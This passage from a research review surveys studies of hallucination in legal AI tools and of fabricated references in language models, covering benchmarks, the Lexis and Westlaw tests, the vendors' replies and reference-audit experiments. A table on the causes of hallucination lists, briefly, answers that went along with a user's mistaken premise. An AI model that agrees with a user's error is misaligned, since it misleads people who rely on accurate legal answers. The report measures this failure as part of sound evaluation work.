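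Results for Thai law cover more current models. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions and marked the answers out of 10 by the standards of the Thai bar exam. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models (which anyone can download) could recall any Thai law. Searching the statutes raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of the other six. With search, the best model scored 7.78 and the best open-weight model 6.39. The scores depend on the quality of the reasoning as well as the correctness of the verdict, so they cannot be converted into a hallucination rate.

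The study also found a problem with answer keys, because the correct answer to a legal question can depend on which version of the law applies. In a case from 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not claim her dead sister's social security payment, because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament added siblings in 2015. A model therefore needs the old text to answer correctly about that case and the current text to answer someone asking about their own claim today. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that none graded whether a model had used the right version of the law.

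### How well models detect false citations

A second model could check citations before a document reaches a court. To test this, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,000 short excerpts from real appeal briefs, half of them with planted faults, and the 300 short statements of holdings that they had checked by hand. They ran the test on 390 of these 1,300 texts. The checkers could search the web and CourtListener and read the opinions they found. The table compares GPT-5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, running Opus 4.8.

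| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citations found | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case names found | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 53% | 4% |
| Misquotations found | 95% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content found | 83% | 66% |
| All faults found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 found more faults, but about three in five of its flags were false alarms. Without search tools, it found only 58.2% of the faults. Page numbers were hard partly because free databases often lack them.

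The perfect scores for non-existent citations may be too optimistic, because the team created these citations using names of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". An invented case in a real series of law reports could be harder to detect.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, because faulty citations would be rarer than in the full dataset, where they made up about a quarter of the total. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 250 of 1,000 citations are false, about 84% of its flags will be correct. If only ten are false, about 14% will be correct, and a lawyer would have to check about 57 flags to find eight false citations.

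Gaps in databases cause some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a search of CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected about two thirds of them. GPT-5 rejected a quarter and confirmed some of the others through web searches.

The same gaps can distort a measured hallucination rate. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of a national registry of court decisions, built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate fell from 15–21% with the first version to 0.1–1.1% with the second, and the ranking of the four systems changed. The drafting experiment was less vulnerable to this problem because it used Westlaw as well as CourtListener.

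Checking a legal claim is easier when the model already has the right document. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. The claims imitate the explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime qualifies for bail)". The models had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision.

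The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, although the researchers used it in building the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage. Overall, the seven models mistook 4.3% of contradicted claims for supported ones, compared with 15.4% of claims that the decision did not address. Claims that mentioned a relevant precedent missing from the decision were the hardest to classify. Six models got between 73% and 95% of these right, but Llama 3.3 70B got only 24% right.

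Some of the errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law the defendant had broken. The benchmark counts the claim as unsupported, and most of the models accepted it because it correctly describes that law. Researchers who assess medical notes also disagree about whether a sound inference is a hallucination.

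Only eight claims were too hard for all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models. Demir later tried this on the multiple-choice questions about holdings. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%. This also made more work for people, because the share of questions sent to a human reviewer even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

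## Legal research tools that retrieve documents

Several commercial legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation with a database of cases, statutes or commentary. This should help most with obscure cases, which models often get wrong when they answer from training alone. But the answer can still be wrong if the search misses the right passage or the model misinterprets it.

### Where a retrieval system can fail

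When Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools, they compared each answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved. They found several kinds of failure:

- The search fetches the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.
- The answer relies on law that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI described the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it.
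- The model misreads the right document. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced.
- The citation does not support the claim. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but Wilgarten is a fictional judge.

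One answer can have several of these faults. The Wilgarten error probably began with a bad search, because the plaintiff in the case was named Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times.

Searching for similar wording works less well in law than in many other fields. An overruled case may match a question as closely as the case that replaced it, and a decision that binds one court may not bind another. Some questions also need legal analysis before the search begins. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved sources about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence.

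The next table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. The columns add up to more than 100% because an answer could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Law that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

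The researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they had to infer the causes of errors. The figures suggest that better search would help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often misread relevant documents.

### The test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues ran their test in spring 2024 and published it in a journal in April 2025. They wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them, or put them on record before the test, so that they could not choose questions because a tool had failed on them. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

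The team tested Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's lawyers. In the table, hallucinated answers include misgrounded ones, and incomplete answers include refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
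| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, the rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for a rate of 17% and six or seven for a rate of 33%. A fourth person relabelled 48 answers without seeing the original labels and matched those labels on 85.4% of them, a kappa of 0.77.

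The team also put the same questions to GPT-4 without a database, and it hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). This suggests that retrieval helps, but the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have encouraged it to guess. Some of the tools' advantage also came from leaving questions unanswered. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

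### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement quoted by infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not designed for research into cases and statutes, and said that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also called it unfair to compare Ask Practical Law AI with Lexis+ AI.

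The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused their three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. The company gave them access after the first version appeared, and they ran the same questions on it in late May. The objection was partly right, since AI-Assisted Research gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also gave about twice as many hallucinated ones.

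Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, then replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

Magesh and colleagues say they chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the marketing implied. They acknowledge that their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use, and add that only the companies know what customers ask. Both results could therefore be right for the questions each used. Counting incomplete answers separately does not explain the gap, because hallucinated answers alone made up 33% of Westlaw's answers. Dahn's reply did not include the questions or the grades, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure.

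LexisNexis' chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the company's lead over Ask Practical Law AI and repeated its narrow promise about linked citations. Even the Wilgarten answer meets that promise, because the cited case exists.

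Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that errors counted in a single rate can differ greatly in harm. A lawyer who reads the cited case will notice if it does not support an otherwise correct answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them requires reading and interpreting the source. Dahn's argument depends on lawyers doing that work every time, and he accepts that they would need to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

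The researchers found many statements in Westlaw's answers that relied on overruled or reversed cases without citing them, which made the answers harder to check. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's own warning system had flagged.

### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analysed eight systems built for research, not commercial products. Each system combined one of four language models with either BM25, a search method that matches keywords, or E5, which compares meanings. The questions covered the GDPR (149 in English) and Luxembourg's civil code (168 in French). The next table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

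| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

Neither search method was best for every model. GPT-5 did better with BM25 and GPT-4 did better with E5, on both sets of questions.

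For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, Das and colleagues report a claim-level rate of 1.5%, an answer-level rate of 20.1% and a strict answer-level rate of 10.7%. All three describe the same 149 answers. These contained an average of 17.9 claims each, or about 2,670 in total, and the hallucinated claims were distributed as follows:

| Hallucinated claims in the answer | Number of answers | Total hallucinated claims |
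|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 149 | 51 |

Thirty of the 149 answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, an answer-level rate of 20.1%. Those 30 answers contained 51 hallucinated claims, or about 1.9% of the 2,670 claims. The published claim-level rate is 1.5%, apparently because the researchers calculated a percentage for each answer and then averaged the percentages, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one.

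The strict rate of 10.7% means 16 answers contained a claim the evidence contradicted. If the labels are consistent, the other 14 affected answers contained only unsupported claims.

One answer in five contained a problem, and this answer-level rate is the one a lawyer needs when planning to use a whole answer. Someone checking claim by claim would find about one problem in every 52 claims. The choice of measure can also change a comparison between systems. Mixtral with E5 had nearly the same answer-level rate on the GDPR, 21.5%, but its claim-level rate was 4.7%, about three times as high. Its answers averaged only six claims, so each had fewer claims that could be wrong.

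The strict figures may not be reliable. Every contradicted claim should also count as hallucinated under the ordinary definition, so the strict rate should never exceed the ordinary rate. Yet the strict answer-level rate is higher in five of the 16 combinations of system and legal source. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. The two measures may be based on different labels or evidence. Experts validated the questions and reference answers, but the hallucination labels still need expert review.

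### Questions with a false premise

One of the GDPR questions asked how the regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it contains no such requirement. The main test included only 13 questions with a false premise like this, and GPT-5 with BM25 did not hallucinate on any of them.

GPT-5 with BM25 did not repeat that perfect score when Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. It hallucinated on 30.8% of the 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR. Across the six systems, the rates on those questions ranged from 11.5% to 53.9%, and every system did worse on them than on general research questions about the GDPR. On false-premise questions about the civil code, the rates ranged from 6.5% to 54.8%, and four of the six systems did worse than on general questions.

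Magesh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with accuracy highest on false-premise questions. This is partly because, for these questions only, they accepted a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of the false-premise questions, but Lexis+ AI often identified the false premise and cited the correct law.

The new questions also changed which system did best. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest answer-level rates, 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code, while GPT-5 with BM25 had rates of 22.5% and 33.8%. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held up, which is broadly true of Llama's weak results but not of which system did best.

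### Comparisons with lawyers

In *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could not use generative AI. It collected the answers in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, one of which proved faulty. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

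The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT could search the web, so this comparison was between legal databases and the open internet, rather than between tools with and without retrieval.

Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor factual errors could still earn two. An accuracy score of 80% therefore does not mean that 20% of answers contained hallucinations. A fifth of the answers could have earned nothing while the rest were perfect, or three fifths could have lost one point each. Graders also deducted points for omissions, which lowered the lawyers' scores because they wrote shorter answers. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

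The lawyers did better on some questions because they understood the context. One was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they mistook it for a real estate question, missed the relevant provisions, or both.

The companies that took part may not represent the market. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If companies with poor results were more likely to withdraw, the published scores overstate the market's performance. At least one participant was also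 a customer of Vals AI.

### A randomised trial with law students

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to complete legal tasks with Vincent AI (which retrieves legal documents), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports 127 students, while Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* reports 137 for the version published later.

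According to LawNext, both tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five. Schwarcz and colleagues also found that Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations. vLex, which made Vincent AI at the time, went further in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), advertising that students who used the tool had fewer hallucinations in their work than those who worked without AI.

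The trial cannot show Vincent AI's own error rate, because the students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work. It also cannot isolate the effect of retrieval, since Vincent AI and o1-preview differed in other ways. Its advantage is that it measured the finished work, which is what a client or court would receive. Two law firms and two universities paid for the study, and the AI companies provided free access to their products.

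### Agents that search in several steps

A legal agent can plan its research, search repeatedly and use one result to decide what to look for next. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. An AI judge checked each agent's working and final answer for 27 types of error. These included errors of law, such as inventing a statute or missing an exception, and errors of process, such as using the wrong search tool or misreading a result.

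The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the common ReAct framework, made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts. This rate is far higher than those for Lexis and Westlaw, but the test was designed to be much harder. For questions with set answers, the researchers had six other models try each question four times and kept only the questions on which all 24 attempts failed. They also counted an attempt as hallucinated if it contained a single error of any type, including an omission, at any stage.

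Zhou and colleagues found that, on questions with set answers, an average of 68% of the attempts that reached the right answer contained an error of law in the working, and 37% contained an error of process. A test that checked only the final answer would have missed all of these errors. Some may have done no harm, if the agent dropped the mistake before it finished. But a lawyer usually needs the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and these results show that a correct conclusion is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

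### Products that have changed since the tests

Magesh and colleagues finished testing Lexis+ AI in April 2024 and noticed its answers changing during the study. LexisNexis has since released a second generation of the tool. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the results for both companies, because the versions tested appear to have been older ones. The same article reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief shows that newer tools still make such errors, though one case can't establish how common they are.

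Vincent AI is now called Vincent by Clio, and OpenAI has replaced o1-preview and the version of ChatGPT in the Vals report. When Vals AI collected answers for the report, none of the three legal tools was known to have added Deep Research, a feature that searches in several steps.

Repeating the 2024 test on current products would be slow. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand, and people with legal training had to read every answer and its sources.

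## Experiments that ask models for references

Researchers can measure how often a model invents sources by asking it for references on a topic and looking up each one. The measured rate depends on the prompt, where the researchers search and how closely a reference has to match an existing work to count as real.

### The first experiments

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short papers, each with at least five scholarly sources, on 42 topics such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched for all 636 cited works in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and elsewhere. If they could not find an article, they browsed the journal issue named in the reference. They counted a cited work as real if its title and authors roughly matched those of an existing work, even if other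 details were wrong.

GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. GPT-4 also cited nearly twice as many works, so the number of invented references per paper fell less sharply, from about 2.9 to 1.8. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited. One of the GPT-3.5 papers included a warning that its bibliography entries were only samples.

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) took the selection criteria from 11 published reviews of shoulder research and asked three chatbots to find studies that met them. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-4 hallucinated 28.6% of its references, GPT-3.5 39.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. These rates come from 362 references, because the paper's total of 471 includes 109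 from the original reviews.

Chelli and colleagues tried each request with and without asking for a minimum number of papers, then kept the version that returned more references. This may have raised the hallucination rates, since a model that can't recall any more papers has to stop or guess.

### Three kinds of faulty reference

The next table gives an example of each way a reference can fail. The first two examples come from Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), and the last comes from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by researchers who check medical sources.

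| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The work does not exist. | GPT-4.1 cited a 2023 article called "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", which nobody has published. |
| The work exists, but its details are wrong. | GPT-4.1 gave the right title for a paper on a neural network called Mega, but invented the co-authors, journal name and page numbers. |
| The work exists but does not support the claim. | GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but its source covered only biphasic ones, which work differently. |

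An invented reference can contain real parts. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method, the model combined authors from one real study with the start of a title from another and the name of a real journal. A search for the authors or the journal would find matches even though the article does not exist.

A reader can catch invented works and wrong details by searching for the title and checking the reference against a database record, but has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

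### How often newer models invent works

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in any of four databases.

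Models fabricated references in 55.4% of the 24,518 responses. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it supplied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of requests, and its fabrication rate was about 13% whether or not declined requests were counted, so it was the more reliable of the two when it gave an answer.

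These passages may be harder than ordinary requests. In 50 of the 69, the original reference was itself a published fabrication, so no real paper may have fitted the text. The models rarely reproduced that fabrication and usually invented a different one.

Other recent experiments also give very different rates. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found rates of 14.23% to 94.93% across 13 models. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the standard version of the chatbot on questions about guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) were fabricated. An earlier study of GPT-4o mini found a rate of 7.9% on similar questions, but the prompts and browsing conditions differed, so the two rates cannot show whether the newer model was better.

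Specialised search tools may avoid inventing references. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a medical service, returned invented references. OpenEvidence does not disclose how it works, but it may retrieve references from existing collections instead of generating them.

The newest models may also do much better from memory. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 invented only one of the 4,940 sections of Thai law that it cited without a search tool. However, there are far fewer statutes in a country than research papers in the world, so this result may not apply to academic references.

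### An audit of ten models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same requests in four fields and checked 69,557 references against CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The models were small or mid-sized and could not search the web. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. By field, the rates were 26.6% for AI research, 39.4% for biomedical research, 41.8% for climate science and 50.1% for structural engineering.

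Many of the references counted as hallucinated point to real works. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The main results count anything below 80 as hallucinated. Another model searched the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. The next table shows how the rates change if references in this range count as real.

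| Model | Hallucinated if below 80 | Hallucinated if below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The lower threshold probably gives a better estimate of how many works do not exist, but it still doesn't separate invented works from real ones cited with wrong details. A reference with the correct title but the wrong authors and year would score 60, so it would count as hallucinated under both thresholds.

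The overall rates also seem to combine two tasks. Some prompts asked the models to recall papers, while others asked them to choose five from a list. Choosing from a list is much easier. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models that chose from papers they had been shown invented at most 1.2% of their citations.

The number of responses in the audit suggests that each model answered about 600 prompts that included lists, enough to produce about 3,000 references. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references, so most of them may have come from the lists. If so, its rate of 11.4% greatly understates how often it invents references when answering from memory.

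The rate also varied with the wording of the request. It was 74.1% when Naser asked for recent advances and 55.0% when he asked for the most important papers on a topic, and every model did worse on recent work. Both rates are well above the overall 41.7%, probably because they exclude the prompts with lists.

Agreement between models helped identify real works. The databases contained 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more gave. If these figures include the prompts with lists, some of the agreement came from models choosing from the same list.

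### Whether asking for references causes the fabrication

Naser concludes that prompting induces fabrication, which is not an intrinsic tendency of the models. His evidence is a control test in which the models explained the same topics and gave no references in any of 3,030 responses. But the prompts for this test included an instruction not to cite papers, authors or references. The result therefore shows that the models followed this instruction, and it cannot show what they would do if the prompts didn't mention references.

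*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that models answering patients' questions often did not disclose their sources unless asked.

Even a neutral control test would not establish the conclusion, because a request for a reference creates the opportunity for an error but doesn't explain why the error happens. Similarly, a model may give a false birthday only when asked for a birthday, but the error still comes from missing knowledge and a tendency to guess.

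The narrower claim that prompts affect the rate has better support, since requests for recent papers produced more errors. The prompts may also have encouraged guessing by asking for at least eight papers, while telling the models to cite only those they were confident existed. A model that could recall only five could not follow both instructions. Researchers could measure this effect by varying or removing the minimum.

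### When a real work looks like an invented one

As with legal citations, a real work can look fabricated if it is missing from the database used to check it. It can also look fabricated if the model gets a few words of the title wrong. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) asked models to fill in missing citations and looked for the results in the Dimensions database, which contained 70.5% of GPT-5.1's references and 39.5% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Claude Opus 4.8 then searched the web for 100 of the unmatched titles from each model to check whether the works existed.

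| What the unmatched title turned out to be | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A real work with the correct title | 21% | 3% |
| A real work with an inaccurate title | 51% | 24% |
| A fabricated work | 28% | 73% |

If every title not matched in the database counted as fabricated, the rates would be about 30% for GPT-5.1 and 60% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Based on the web search, they were probably nearer 8% and 44%, so relying on the database alone would hide much of the relative difference between the models.

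Searching several databases reduces the problem. Topaz and colleagues searched four, including OpenAlex, which helped them find 548 real works from outside biomedicine. They also accepted slightly inaccurate titles, but checked these matches by hand in case a title belonged to a different paper. In their study of Thai law, Akarajaradwong and colleagues instead excluded any citation that they could not confirm or rule out using their collection of statutes.

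### Why models recall well-known works better

A famous paper appears in thousands of bibliographies, so a model has many chances to learn its details. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 referred to real papers but contained errors, and 17 were invented. References to real papers were more accurate when the papers had more citations, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. GPT-4.1 reproduced the references for papers with more than about 1,200 citations almost word for word.

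The model could often give the title and first author of a moderately cited paper, but it needed many more repetitions to learn the journal and page numbers.

Fabrication rates also vary by topic. According to Naser, an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references about major depression but 28% to 29% of those about less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder.

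Repetition alone does not explain why models make so many more errors in references than the theory by Kalai and colleagues predicts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, suggest that limited space in the network is part of the reason. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the accuracy of each reference from 0 to 1. In 16 models of known size, this formula accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores:

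quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, so additional parameters or works make the most difference in the middle of the range. Ten times as many works on a topic raised the score there by about 0.08, and ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family.

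Smith and colleagues explain the formula in three steps:

1. A network has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap.
2. When the network retrieves one fact, the others interfere with it. Interference is weaker in a larger network, which has more room.
3. A fact that appears often in the training text leaves a stronger signal. The model recalls it correctly if the signal is stronger than the interference.

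The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the number of works on a topic also determines how many correct answers are available. Some topics had fewer than 50 works, so finding ten real ones would be difficult even if the model had learned each one fairly well.

### Real works with wrong details

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied wrong details separately from invented works. The researchers gave three models the title and one or two authors of each of 931 real papers and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a format that many scientists use to store references. All three models could search the web.

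The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. More than half of the errors were missing details. Other entries named the wrong journal, such as *JCO Oncology Practice* instead of the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*.

| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
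| Published in 2025 or 2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

The models did much worse on new papers, so Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory even when they can search. New papers may also be harder to find online, which would produce a similar pattern.

The 50.9% is based on a lenient standard that counted an author list as correct if the first author's surname was right. Requiring every surname to be right lowered the accuracy of author lists from 90.7% to 79.6%. Topaz and colleagues found a larger problem in models without search, where only 51.7% of references that led to a real paper had a correct author list. When a list was wrong, the models usually gave the right first author and invented the others.

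A program that copies the official record can correct many of these errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave the models records from a tool called clibib and asked them to revise their entries, the share that were entirely correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so an entry that copied a mistake from clibib could count as correct.

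### Sources that do not support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, which splits an answer to a medical question into individual statements and uses a language model to check each one against the sources the answer cites. Stanford HAI reports that, in an early version of the study, the checker agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

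The team tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported.

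An unsupported statement can still be true, so 30% is not the share of medical claims that were false. But some sources contradicted the answers that cited them. In the early version, GPT-4 with web search stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source concluded that the evidence did not support this assumption.

Results also varied by type of question. The researchers based two groups of questions on medical reference websites and a third on a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. Sources fully supported only 30% of GPT-4's answers to the Reddit questions, a lower share than for the other two groups.

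Even a source that supports the claim may be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends checking whether the source is current, reliable and relevant to the person asking. For example, a study of healthy adults might support a general statement about a drug without showing that the drug is safe for a pregnant woman.

### Links that fail or never existed

Chatbots that search the web usually cite links instead of formal references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether those links work. If a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If they found a copy, they treated the page as having gone offline. Otherwise, they treated the link as hallucinated.

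One study compared eight models that could search the web with two deep research agents, which write long reports. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% had apparently never existed.

| System | Links per question | Links that failed | Links that apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |

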